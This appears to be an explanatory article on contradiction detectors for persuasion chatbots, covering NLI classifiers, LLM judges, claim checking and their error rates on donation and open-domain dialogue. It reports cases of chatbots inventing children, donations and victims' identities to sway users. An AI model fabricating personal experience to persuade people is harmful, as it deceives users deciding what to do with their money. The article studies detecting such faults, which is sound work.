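# Contradiction detectors in persuasion dialogue: training penalties, filters and rerankers

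## What problem do contradiction detectors address in persuasion dialogue?

A persuasion dialogue system is a chatbot built to change what someone believes or does, such as getting them to give to a charity or take more care of their health. The persuader, here usually the chatbot, tries to persuade the persuadee. Current systems mostly use language models to write their replies, and these models sometimes contradict what they wrote a few turns earlier, repeat themselves, or make things up. A contradiction detector is any model or rule that flags a turn as conflicting with something stated earlier. Developers can use its output while training the chatbot, to make bad replies less likely, or while the chatbot runs, to stop a bad reply before anyone reads it.

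Many detectors use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Few persuasion systems have used an NLI classifier, either to penalize contradictions during training or to filter or rerank replies. For the best-known system, a donation chatbot called PersRFI, Shi, Li and colleagues tried such a classifier but settled for a simpler checker (*Refine and Imitate*, 2020). Much of the evidence therefore has to come from open-domain chat, where the chatbot's only aim is to keep the conversation going.

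### Three faults, and what exposes each

Suppose a chatbot asks a woman to give part of a $2 payment to Save the Children, an international children's charity. She asks whether it has given anything, and it replies that it hasn't yet. It asks whether she would like to make a donation today, and she says she can't afford to this month. It describes the charity's work, then repeats the question in the same words. She says no again. Then it says that it gave a dollar yesterday, before they started talking, and that its daughter went to bed hungry until the charity helped.

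The transcript alone shows that the claim about yesterday's dollar contradicts the earlier reply. Word overlap is enough to detect the repeated request, but judging whether a repetition is needless takes a little more work. If she had asked how to donate and later asked for a reminder, repeating the same sentence would have been right, and Shi and colleagues make an exception for this case. The claim about a daughter is a fabrication, or made-up claim. No earlier turn mentions children, so nothing in the transcript conflicts with it. Detecting it requires outside knowledge, even if only the fact that software has no children.

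A reply can be both a contradiction and a fabrication. The chatbot's claim about the dollar is also fabricated, because it has no money to give. If it had claimed from the first turn to give every month, its replies would have been consistent but false throughout. A contradiction detector catches the dollar claim only because it conflicts with something true the chatbot wrote earlier.

In one published transcript, PersRFI told a user that it had a daughter and knew what going to bed hungry was like. The user, who had already agreed to give $1, scored the conversation five out of five for consistency. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes a donation chatbot that made up a girl named Maria and said the charity had saved her from poverty. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire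 for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that accounts posting AI-written content in an experiment posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counselor. An invented identity like that can stay consistent as long as the model doesn't contradict it.

### The donation task

Most of the persuasion research covered here uses the task and dataset from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which randomly paired paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk as persuader and persuadee. The persuader tried to convince the persuadee to donate part of the task payment to Save the Children. Persuaders got strategy tips with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Each person had to complete at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to donate, up to the full payment.

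The result, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations between humans. The mean donation was $0.35, and 54% of persuadees gave something. The private entry matters because people do not always do what they said in the chat. In an annotated subset, 88 of the persuadees who had agreed to donate gave nothing. (Wang and colleagues report this as 43%, but 88 of the 236 they count would be 37%.) Measuring a system's success by promises will therefore overstate it.

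The human persuaders also used strategies that become awkward when software copies them. Wang and colleagues labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations with ten persuasion strategies. These include "self-modeling" (150 sentences), where persuaders announce their own donation for the other person to match, and "personal story" (91 sentences), which covers stories about someone's giving or a child the charity helped. A human persuader could write these sincerely, since persuaders were free to donate and 42% did. A language model trained on these conversations learns to produce the same sentences without any donation or experience of its own, so some of its fabrications accurately imitate good human persuasion.

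### Why a contradiction might cost a donation

Wang and colleagues distinguish negotiation, in which both sides look for terms they can accept, from persuasion, in which one side tries to change a particular person's mind. Shi and colleagues call the persuasion task non-collaborative for this reason. Someone booking a restaurant table through a chatbot wants what it is built to provide, and will usually rephrase and carry on if it makes a mistake. The persuadee in the donation task came to earn money and loses some of it by agreeing to donate, so a contradiction gives them a reason to stop listening.

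That's plausible, but the existing studies test it indirectly. A direct test would insert contradictions into some donation dialogues, leave them out of others, and compare the donations.

The closest study is *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a donation experiment with 790 people. Its chatbot was called "Jessie" for some participants and "Jessie (bot)" for others. The label hardly affected what people believed, as about a third of each group thought they were talking to a human. People who thought so were more likely to donate, and those who saw the plain name but suspected a bot were the least likely. One of the latter said that Jessie "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Repetition may therefore make people suspect a bot, which may make them less likely to donate. But neither repetition nor suspicion was randomly assigned, and people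 already inclined to donate may simply think better of whoever they are talking to.

Repetition, at least, reliably bothers people. Furumai and colleagues had 160 crowdworkers each talk to one of four donation chatbots and found that repetition was a common weakness of all four, especially with users who kept saying no. Annotators in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) still complained about repeated expressions.

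Fabrication seems to make a bot less persuasive only when users detect it, and most users have no way to do so. Furumai and colleagues call falsehoods "catastrophic in persuasion" when users find them out, and one of their users objected to a bot that claimed to donate regularly. In general, though, their users rated the bots as if everything they wrote were true. One of the four bots, plain GPT-3.5, scored 3.5 out of 5 for persuasiveness even though the charity's own documents supported only 76.1% of its claims.

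Studies outside persuasion suggest, with caveats, that inconsistency reduces trust. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one to three AI-written answers to a factual question. When the answers disagreed, readers thought the AI was less capable, though they understood the material better. The answers were separate passages, and none was meant to persuade. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, which surveyed 31 graduate students, those who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.617), but the inconsistency was in style and layout. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied a social chatbot that passed on misinformation. Users described lasting damage to their trust when a webpage or a second, expert chatbot made the correction, while a chatbot that corrected itself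 came across as honest. This suggests that detectors could prompt a chatbot to openly correct a bad turn it has already sent, a use that rarely appears in persuasion work.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 political debates among 13 humans and nine language-model setups. Crowdworkers ranked all nine setups as more persuasive than every human, but the models did substantially worse under formal rules of argument. This is some evidence against the idea that weak logic makes speakers less persuasive, since the two rankings should have been more alike if it did. However, the crowdworkers read excerpts of only four turns, which leaves little room for a speaker to contradict something from much earlier. Losing under the formal rules is also different from being inconsistent, because a debater loses by conceding the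 opponent's claim or retracting their own.

The debate platform helps define contradiction by keeping a list of commitments for each speaker. A claim adds an entry, and a retraction removes it. On that view, a persuader contradicts itself if it asserts something while the opposite is still on its list, but not if it has openly retracted the earlier claim.

The case for stopping a persuader from repeating itself is decent, but the case for stopping it from contradicting itself rests mostly on common sense. Contradictions also matter regardless of their effect on donations, because someone deciding what to do with their money shouldn't be working from two incompatible accounts.

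### The terms, and where a detector can act

NLI takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is "I have never given to a charity," then "I have never given to Save the Children" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "I gave Save the Children a dollar yesterday" is a contradiction. "I have a daughter" is neutral because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out, and a fresh fabrication gets the same label.

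Classifiers learn the labels from examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,000 sentence pairs that people had written from image captions. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied the idea to chatbots with a looser definition of contradiction. They count two utterances as contradictory when the same person would be unlikely to say both, so "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor", although a person could be both. They also assume that every contradiction is between two sentences. But someone who says they give away a tenth of their pay, earned $500 last month and gave away $20 of it has contradicted themselves, even though no two of those statements conflict.

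A detector can be an NLI classifier, a set of rules, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to check another model's turns. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, prompts its judge to list any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one.

Whatever the detector is, it works on candidates, the several replies a model generates for the same turn. After the woman says she can't afford it, the model might produce one reply asking for ten cents, one describing a school programme, and one thanking her for her donation. The third conflicts with what she just said. The detector's verdict on it can go to either of two places:

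```
In training:   dialogue so far → candidates → detector → reward → changed model
When running:  dialogue so far → candidates → detector → discard or reorder → reply sent
```

On the second line, filtering means discarding flagged candidates, so the system never sends the thank-you. Reranking means reordering the candidates by a score that includes the verdict. If the thank-you starts with the best score, 0.9, and the flag subtracts 0.5, it drops to 0.4, behind the school programme at 0.6. Reranking is less strict than filtering, because the thank-you would still have ranked first if every other candidate had scored below 0.4.

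The first line changes the model itself. Researchers treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over replies. After her refusal, for example, it might give the ten-cent request a probability of 0.5 and the school programme 0.5. A reward is a number that measures how good a reply was, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards replies with higher rewards. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, reward progress towards a donation and deduct for a change of mind, though their policy picks one of 27 persuasion strategies, whereas others pick whole replies. A training penalty is a negative reward, or an added loss, for flagged replies. If the thank-you receives −2 and an acceptable reply receives +2, the model becomes less likely to write the thank-you, even after the developers switch the detector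 off.

A model chasing reward can drift into strange habits. The easiest way never to contradict yourself is to say next to nothing. So developers often add a charge for straying from the original model, and they measure the straying with the KL divergence. For a trained policy p and an original policy q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ),

with the sum running over all possible replies s. Suppose training moves the two replies above from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

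Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real contradictions that it flags. If 20 of 200 candidates contain a contradiction and the detector flags 16 candidates, 12 of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A filter throws away good replies when precision is poor and lets bad ones through when recall is poor. In training, every wrong flag makes the model less likely to produce a harmless sentence. Neither number measures coverage, the range of faults a detector could flag given what it compares a turn with. A detector that compares each turn only with earlier ones could reach 100% on both and still fail to flag the example of the hungry daughter.

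## How does a detector decide that one turn contradicts another?

An NLI classifier is a neural network that takes two pieces of text and outputs a probability for each label, including contradiction. It learns from labelled examples rather than applying a written definition, so what it flags depends on which pairs its builders labelled as contradictions. It also depends on which two pieces of text they give it when it runs. Some newer detectors use a large language model or fixed rules instead, but their builders still have to decide what counts as a conflict and which texts to compare.

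### Making contradictions by swapping facts

Welleck and colleagues produced most of their labels without asking anyone to judge a pair. They started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers play characters described by a few profile sentences, such as "I have a pet dog". Other crowdworkers reduced each of the 10,832 profile sentences to a triple, in this case (i, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to any line of chat in which a character with that profile sentence mentioned a dog or used very similar words to the profile.

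Two sentences with the same triple count as an entailment. Neutral pairs combine a profile sentence with small talk, or two facts that have nothing to do with each other, such as owning a car and owning a pet. Three kinds of swap produce the contradictions:

| What changes | One sentence | The other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (like, dislike) | "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden" | "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" |
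| Entity (short, tall) | "height is missing from my stature" | "i am 7 foot tall" |
| Number (3, 4) | "i have a brother and 3 sisters" | "i have a brother and four sisters" |

The training set has 310,110 pairs, of which 110,110 are contradictions. Entity swaps account for 71% of the contradictions. Swapping an entity creates a contradiction only if the relation can have just one value at a time, so Welleck and colleagues listed the relations for which they assumed this, including birthplace, marital status, profession and favourite food. The training data therefore reflect their broad definition of contradiction, under which being a lawyer contradicts being a doctor.

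The rules also mislabel some pairs. Three crowdworkers relabelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the rule's label for only 12,376, or 75%. Welleck and colleagues made a cleaner test set from those pairs but did not check the training pairs this way.

The content of the pairs is a bigger worry for persuasion. Nearly all of them have a profile sentence on at least one side, so the classifier mostly learns to compare a line of chat with a profile, which a donation chatbot may not have. The roughly sixty relation types cover jobs, homes, pets, family and tastes, and none is about giving money, so the classifier has to generalize from statements about pets and favourite foods to contradictions like "I haven't given yet" and "I gave a dollar yesterday". Because every example is a pair, the training data also contains no conflicts among three statements.

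Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, used the same chats without human labels. The premise was the conversation so far, and the hypothesis was the next reply. They labelled the real reply as an entailment, and a random line from another conversation or a stock reply like "I don't know" as neutral. For contradictions, they combined random words from the conversation into fake replies and added some genuine contradictions from a general NLI dataset. This produced 1.1 million pairs, but a classifier can label many of them correctly just by telling real sentences from random words. Human raters preferred the replies that the trained classifier labelled as contradictions to those it labelled neutral, which suggests that it mostly measured whether a reply was on topic.

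### Contradictions that people wrote

To build their dataset, DECODE, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020, *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥*) showed crowdworkers part of a real conversation and asked them to add one or two lines so that the last line contradicted something earlier. The workers then marked which earlier lines were involved in the contradiction. Nobody could write more than 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits.

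They collected 17,713 contradicting dialogues this way, from four collections covering factual topics, emotional experiences and everyday chat. For the development and test sets, they kept only dialogues where three other people all agreed there was a contradiction, 4,121 in total. An equal number of ordinary dialogues, matched for length, serve as the non-contradictions.

People write contradictions that swaps would probably never produce. In one dialogue, a speaker hopes that some old friends will "continue to stay in touch" and in the next turn advises forgetting about them. Both turns give advice, and a persuader could easily contradict itself in this way. Nie and colleagues also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end in a contradiction. In one, a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom, but when asked how many kids it has, it replies that it doesn't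 have any yet. Neither line negates the other, so to catch the contradiction a detector must have learned that a stay-at-home mom has children.

Researchers can use the marked evidence to test a detector. Deleting the earlier lines that the last line contradicts removes the contradiction. If the detector still flags the last line, it must be responding to something else, perhaps to the kind of sentence people write when asked to contradict themselves.

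### The whole history, or one pair at a time

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of feeding a dialogue to a classifier. Both use the same kind of pretrained language model, and both output the probability that the newest turn, uₙ, is a contradiction. One joins all the earlier turns into a single text, with markers for who is speaking:

P = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

The other takes only the earlier turns by the same speaker, pairs each with the new turn, and keeps the highest probability:

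P = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over every earlier turn uᵢ by that speaker

Suppose a donation chatbot has written these three turns, with the woman's replies in between:

1. "Would you like to hear about Save the Children?"
2. "No, I haven't given them anything yet."
3. "They run school programmes."

Its next candidate is "I gave them a dollar yesterday." The pairwise detector runs three times and might return 0.01, 0.93 and 0.02. The maximum, 0.93, is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the candidate and identifies turn 2 as the evidence, because that pair produced the maximum. The whole-history detector runs once and might return 0.90, which doesn't show where the conflict is.

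The whole-history design has more information, and it did slightly better on dialogues like those it was trained on. But when Nie and colleagues deleted the contradicted lines, it usually still flagged the last line. The pairwise design made this mistake much less often and also did better on conversations with real chatbots. They concluded that the whole-history model had learned superficial patterns in the training dialogues, whereas the pairwise model has to compare two specific statements.

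However, pairing only the chatbot's own turns leaves out what the other speaker said. Suppose the woman asks "Have you given anything yourself?" and the chatbot's second turn is "Not yet." Her question isn't in any pair, and "Not yet" alone doesn't conflict with having given a dollar, so the detector will probably miss the contradiction. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker brought up. Pairing also can't flag a chatbot that thanks the woman for a donation she has just refused to make, because her refusal isn't in any pair either.

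Pairwise scoring also misses conflicts spread over several turns, like the earlier example about giving away a tenth of one's pay. Every pair gets a low probability, so the maximum is low too. A whole-history detector at least receives all three turns as input, although it may not have learned to combine them.

Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the conversation goes on, because one wrongly flagged pair is enough to flag the turn. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pairs and its errors are independent, a turn with ten predecessors has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of being wrongly flagged. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

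Neither design separates contradictions from open corrections. If the chatbot writes "I told you I gave a dollar, but that was wrong", the new turn conflicts with the old one, and a detector may well flag it. The persuadee can change her mind too, which is the aim of persuasion. If she refuses and later offers ten cents, the chatbot should go by the later statement. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this distinction for the user's side of a conversation. It labels explicit revisions separately from implicit conflicts, as when a user plans a trip with young children and then requests a late-night jazz show without mentioning any change of plan. The paper also describes CDConv, a Chinese benchmark with a separate category for contradictions inside a single sentence, which a detector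 that only pairs each reply with earlier turns doesn't check for.

### Asking a language model for the conflicting lines

An LLM judge can read the whole conversation and still point to the specific lines that a new line contradicts. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its judge, which also supplies training rewards. Given the conversation so far and the new line, the judge returns one sentence of reasoning, then a list of conflicting lines. A program then removes the other speaker's lines from the list. If the list is empty, the new line counts as consistent.

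*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* defines its score for a whole dialogue as

C = 1/(T−1) · Σ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

where T is the number of lines by the speaker, the sum runs over every line rₜ after the first, rᵢ is any earlier line, and J is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for a conflicting one. Taking the minimum consistency amounts to taking the maximum contradiction, so this is the pairwise definition again, with yes-or-no verdicts. Putting all the earlier lines in one prompt saves a lot of work. A speaker with 20 lines has 190 pairs, but the judge needs only 19 calls. And since the woman's question is in the prompt, the judge has what it needs to interpret "Not yet." It still doesn't report the misplaced thank-you, because it lists only conflicts with the speaker's own lines.

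A classifier learns what counts as a contradiction from its training pairs, but developers can change what a judge counts as one by rewording its prompt. This judge's prompt specifies a "CLEAR conflict or inconsistency". *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates test conversations for LLM judges, uses much subtler contradictions. Its instructions for writing a self-contradiction forbid obvious reversals and suggest shifting a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". A donation chatbot might do the same by first describing schools as the charity's main work and later as one of its many activities. A judge looking only for clear conflicts could reasonably let this pass, so developers have to decide whether they want such shifts flagged.

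The same work has a second prompt that compares a single line with the speaker's written background, without the conversation. With this prompt, the judge looks for contradictions and also for lines whose intention doesn't fit the background, which makes it much stricter. One simulated character, Ethan, is a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. When he describes rescuing a hiker from a cliff, the judge labels the line a contradiction because his background doesn't mention search and rescue or climbing. Ordinary NLI would label the pair neutral. A judge this strict might catch a donation chatbot that invents a daughter, if the developers had written it a background without one. It might also flag harmless details that they left out of the background.

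A third check looks for changes that don't show in any single line. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the background, the speaking model answers them partway through the conversation, and the judge marks the answers. If the background describes someone who avoids crowds and the model now answers that it loves them, it has drifted, even if nothing it has said in the conversation conflicts with the background. Developers need to be able to question the model itself, so they can't run this check on a transcript alone.

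### Checking a reply claim by claim

A single reply often contains several claims, and only one may be wrong. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, split replies up before checking them. They designed VISTA to evaluate chatbots that answer from a retrieved document, which for a donation chatbot could be a page from the charity's website. Suppose the chatbot writes "I gave them a dollar yesterday, and they run schools in Kenya." VISTA then works as follows:

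1. An LLM breaks the reply into standalone claims, using the conversation to replace pronouns with names. Here it would produce "The persuader gave Save the Children a dollar yesterday" and "Save the Children runs schools in Kenya". It also lists anything the reply takes for granted.
2. For each claim, an LLM checks the document and a store of claims from earlier turns. It labels the claim as verified or unverifiable.
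3. An LLM sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (opinions and personal experiences), and abstentions such as "I don't know".
4. A program adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store, drops the rest, and moves on to the next turn.

If the page doesn't mention Kenya, the claim about schools lacks evidence. A pairwise detector wouldn't flag the claim, because it doesn't contradict anything the chatbot wrote earlier. VISTA therefore covers more kinds of error than a pairwise detector.

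It's harder to predict how the LLM will label the claim about the dollar, because two labels can apply and it must choose exactly one. The instructions for step 3 put personal experiences, such as having seen the Mona Lisa, out of scope. But if the store already contains "The persuader has not given anything", the claim is also contradicted. Lewis and colleagues intend "contradicted" to cover conflicts with earlier verified facts, and their prompt includes the stored claims for this purpose. However, the prompt's definition of the label mentions only the document. If the LLM picks "out of scope", the false claim enters the store and becomes part of the background for later turns.

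Splitting a reply into claims can also remove the context that makes a conflict obvious. By default, the LLM is given the conversation in step 1 but not in steps 2 and 3. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says in one claim that its brother lives out of town and in another that its brother lives in the city. On their own, these claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes clear there is only one. Adding the full conversation to steps 2 and 3 improved contradiction detection for all five language models they tried.

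### Keeping a graph of facts

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) also uses triples, but extracts them while the detector runs instead of using them to make training data. An LLM reads each turn and writes out its triples, which the system builds into a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are entities and the links are facts about them. The remaining steps use only fixed rules and similarity scores, so the same triples always lead to the same verdict.

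In the main example, a chatbot first claims that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The system identifies "skipping breakfast" as the same entity in both triples and compares the two facts attached to it. It represents each phrase as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, which shows that "metabolism" and "metabolic rate" are close in meaning. Only one of the facts contains a negation, so the negation rule applies, with a confidence of 0.95. The turn's logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence, or 0.05. The system also records the two facts and the rule so that a person can check the decision.

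If there is no such negation, the system tries other rules in a fixed order. One looks for opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", using a handwritten dictionary, and another looks for different numbers in otherwise similar facts. A further rule applies when a relation can have only one value. The LLM marks each fact as exclusive, like a birthplace, or additive, like owning a pet, when it extracts the triple. Welleck and colleagues made the same judgment once for each relation, while here the LLM makes it for every new fact. (The simpler checker that Shi and colleagues settled on for PersRFI also compares stored attributes and values.)

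The last rule is much looser. It matches facts with similar relations and moderately different objects, and one of its test cases pairs washing dirty dishes with sweeping the kitchen floor. Plenty of people do both, so a low logic score can mean that the conversation has drifted without anyone contradicting themselves.

Shil and Samui's system handles some changes of mind. When a user writes something like "change the slogan to…", the system leaves the old slogan out of the comparison. But it looks for these requests only in the user's messages, so if a persuader corrects itself without being asked, its earlier statement is still compared.

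First-person claims, which persuaders make often, are also difficult. The system doesn't compare facts through very general entities such as "I", "you" and "this", because these would connect nearly everything in a conversation. It therefore compares two claims about the speaker only if they share another entity. If the LLM extracts (I, have not given to, Save the Children) and later (I, gave a dollar to, Save the Children), both facts include the charity, so the negation rule can apply. If it instead extracts (I, have not given, anything) and (I, gave, a dollar), the facts share only "I", and the system never compares them.

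## How often are the detectors wrong?

On tests where half the examples are contradictions, the best detectors classify more than nine in ten examples correctly. Contradictions are much rarer in natural conversation, so even a modest rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The best detector from 2020 raised about three false alarms for every contradiction it found. Newer language models do considerably better, but most of their flags would probably still be wrong where contradictions are rare.

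### Scores on balanced tests

Nie and colleagues tested their detectors on 4,216 DECODE dialogues written by people and on 764 conversations with chatbots. Half the dialogues in each set end in a contradiction, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the results for detectors built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model:

| Design | Training data | DECODE test | Chats with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
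| Pairwise | DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% |
| Pairwise | Dialogue NLI | 76.54% | 75.26% |
| Pairwise | General NLI datasets | 77.40% | 73.17% |
| Whole history | DECODE | 96.85% | 70.03% |

The whole-history design has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the second. The deletion test, which removed the contradicted lines from 2,011 dialogues, shows why. The pairwise detector was right on 78.4% of these dialogues and the whole-history detector on only 34.4%, which is worse than random guessing.

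The superficial patterns it learned help on the DECODE test, where only the contradicting dialogues contain lines written on request, but they help much less on replies from chatbots. The pairwise detector also has this problem to some extent, since it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the altered dialogues.

A detector can reach the correct verdict using the wrong evidence. When Nie and colleagues also required the pairwise detector to pick out exactly the right earlier lines, its score on the DECODE test fell from 93.19% to 80.86%. The detector with the highest score on this test may also not be the best one for real chatbots. Replacing RoBERTa with BART, another pretrained model, raised the DECODE score to 94.47% but lowered the score on chats with bots to 79.19%.

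Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly by hiding one of the two sentences from the classifier. In 2018, Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It scored 51.52% on their cleaned test set, against 34.96% for always choosing the most common of the three labels. Their best classifier, which used both sentences, scored 92.45%, so shortcuts explain some of its success but far from all. Shortcuts were a bigger problem in the image-caption dataset, where a classifier could reach 69% from one sentence.

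Welleck and colleagues also tested Dialogue NLI with a classifier trained on image captions, which scored 47.03%. It did worse than the dialogue-trained classifier that saw only one of the two sentences, even though it saw both. They attributed this to the difference between captions and chat. Classifiers trained on Dialogue NLI have a similar but milder problem on DECODE, as the table shows. Donation dialogues would be another change of domain, and Shi and colleagues left adapting their Dialogue NLI classifier to them for future work.

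### When contradictions are rare

Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every chatbot turn in the original 764 conversations, without balancing anything. These contain 8,933 utterances and only 381 contradictions. The pairwise detector trained on DECODE was again the best, with a recall of 74.28% and a precision of 23.94%. In numbers of turns, that means:

- 0.7428 × 381 ≈ 283 contradictions found, and 98 missed
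- 283 ÷ 0.2394 ≈ 1,182 flags altogether
- 1,182 − 283 ≈ 899 false alarms

The whole-history detector trained on the same data was worse on both counts, with a recall of 50.13% and a precision of 17.05%.

The precision, the recall and the 381 contradictions imply 899 false alarms, whatever the total number of turns. The false alarm rate is less certain because the paper doesn't make clear how many turns the detector scored. It gives 8,933 as the total for the conversations, which would include the humans' turns, but the detector's scores cover only the chatbots' turns. If all 8,933 were chatbot turns, the detector wrongly flagged 899 of the 8,552 that weren't contradictions, or 10.5%. If only half were, the rate is about 22%. In a donation dialogue where the chatbot takes ten turns, that's one or two false alarms per conversation.

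Accuracy is a poor measure here because contradictions are rare. Across all 8,933 utterances, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95.73% of the time, while the best detector would be right about 89%.

Precision depends on how common contradictions are. If a share b of turns are contradictions, and a detector has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

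With recall r = 0.743 and false-positive rate f = 0.105, the detector's precision is 88% when half the turns are contradictions. Precision falls to 24% when 4.3% of turns are contradictions, as in these chats, and to 7% when 1% are.

The contradiction rate may be closer to 1% for a current chatbot. The chatbots in this test date from 2020 or earlier, and Nie and colleagues told some of the workers to goad them into contradicting themselves. Lewis and colleagues had people label 888 claims from chatbot conversations, deliberately adding conversations in which a model had detected contradictions. Only 8 claims (0.9%) were contradicted by the source document or an earlier turn.

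If you picked one contradiction and one harmless turn at random, the detector would give the contradiction the higher score about 87% of the time. It flagged 74.3% of the turns that all three annotators considered contradictions, but only 5.5% of the turns written by humans. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more contradictions.

Errors also matter less when a detector is used to compare whole systems. Nie and colleagues averaged a detector's scores for each chatbot and found a correlation of 0.81 between these averages and how often people thought the chatbot contradicted itself. A detector can therefore show which of two chatbots is more consistent even if it is wrong about most of the turns it flags.

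### Contradictions that chatbots write

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected contradictions that chatbots produced by accident, whereas people wrote those in DECODE's training set on purpose. They gave eight models conversations ending in a follow-up question, which tends to draw out contradictions. In one example, someone who has hurt a toe doing ballet is asked whether they practise often. A persuadee asks the same kind of question when a chatbot says it has donated and they reply, "How much did you give?" Three workers judged each of the models' replies, which produced a collection of 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 consistent ones.

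Sato and colleagues then trained two pairwise detectors on equal amounts of data, one from DECODE and one from their own collection. They gave each detector the relevant earlier line, so neither had to search for it. The DECODE detector scored 95.2% on contradictions written by people but only 54.0% to 65.5% on those written by the eight models, where guessing would score 50%. The other detector scored 69.0% to 80.0% on the models' replies, even though its training data left out replies from the model it was tested on. Better training data helps, but this detector was still wrong on at least a fifth of the replies.

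Chatbots sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply, which people rarely do. One model wrote that it had been to a place before and, in the next sentence, that the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight models, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions included a conflict of this kind, compared with none of 200 contradictions written by people.

Chatbots' contradictions are also vaguer than people's. In one conversation, a speaker has had a promising interview. Asked how it went, the model replies that it must have gone well because "they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction unless the model means a second interview. When at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78.4% of the cases written by people but only 30.4% of those written by models. So some of a detector's apparent errors are cases that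 people also disagree about. DECODE's test set leaves these cases out because it required unanimous agreement.

ChatGPT contradicted itself so rarely that Sato and colleagues left it out of one of their tests, because finding enough examples would have cost too much. As chatbots contradict themselves less, a detector's precision falls, because a larger share of the turns it checks contain no contradiction.

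### How much better are language models at this?

Lewis and colleagues tested five language models on 500 dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection, half of them with contradictions. They tried each model as a simple LLM judge and inside VISTA, their claim-by-claim checker, with and without the full conversation in the checking steps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are:

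| Model | VISTA without conversation | VISTA with conversation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 found 15.2% of the contradictions without the conversation and 86.4% with it. Splitting a reply into separate claims helped most of the other models when they had the conversation, but GPT-5 did slightly better as a simple judge, without this step.

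As a judge, Llama scored 67.0 on this test, only 0.3 points more than it would have scored by flagging every dialogue. It flagged 94.4% of the contradictions and about 87% of the harmless dialogues.

As a judge, GPT-5 was right 89.4% of the time. Sato and colleagues' RoBERTa detector, a much smaller model trained for the task, was right 69% to 80% of the time on other samples from the same collection. GPT-4o did no better than that detector, at 78.2%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well have improved on it.

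*TWIST* (Panda, 2026) tested something close to filtering. The detector gets a draft message and must decide whether it contradicts what the recipient said earlier in a conversation of 369 to 689 turns. A chatbot thanking a woman for a donation she has just refused to make would be one such contradiction. The test has 38 contradictory drafts, 61 ordinary consistent ones, and 62 that look contradictory but aren't.

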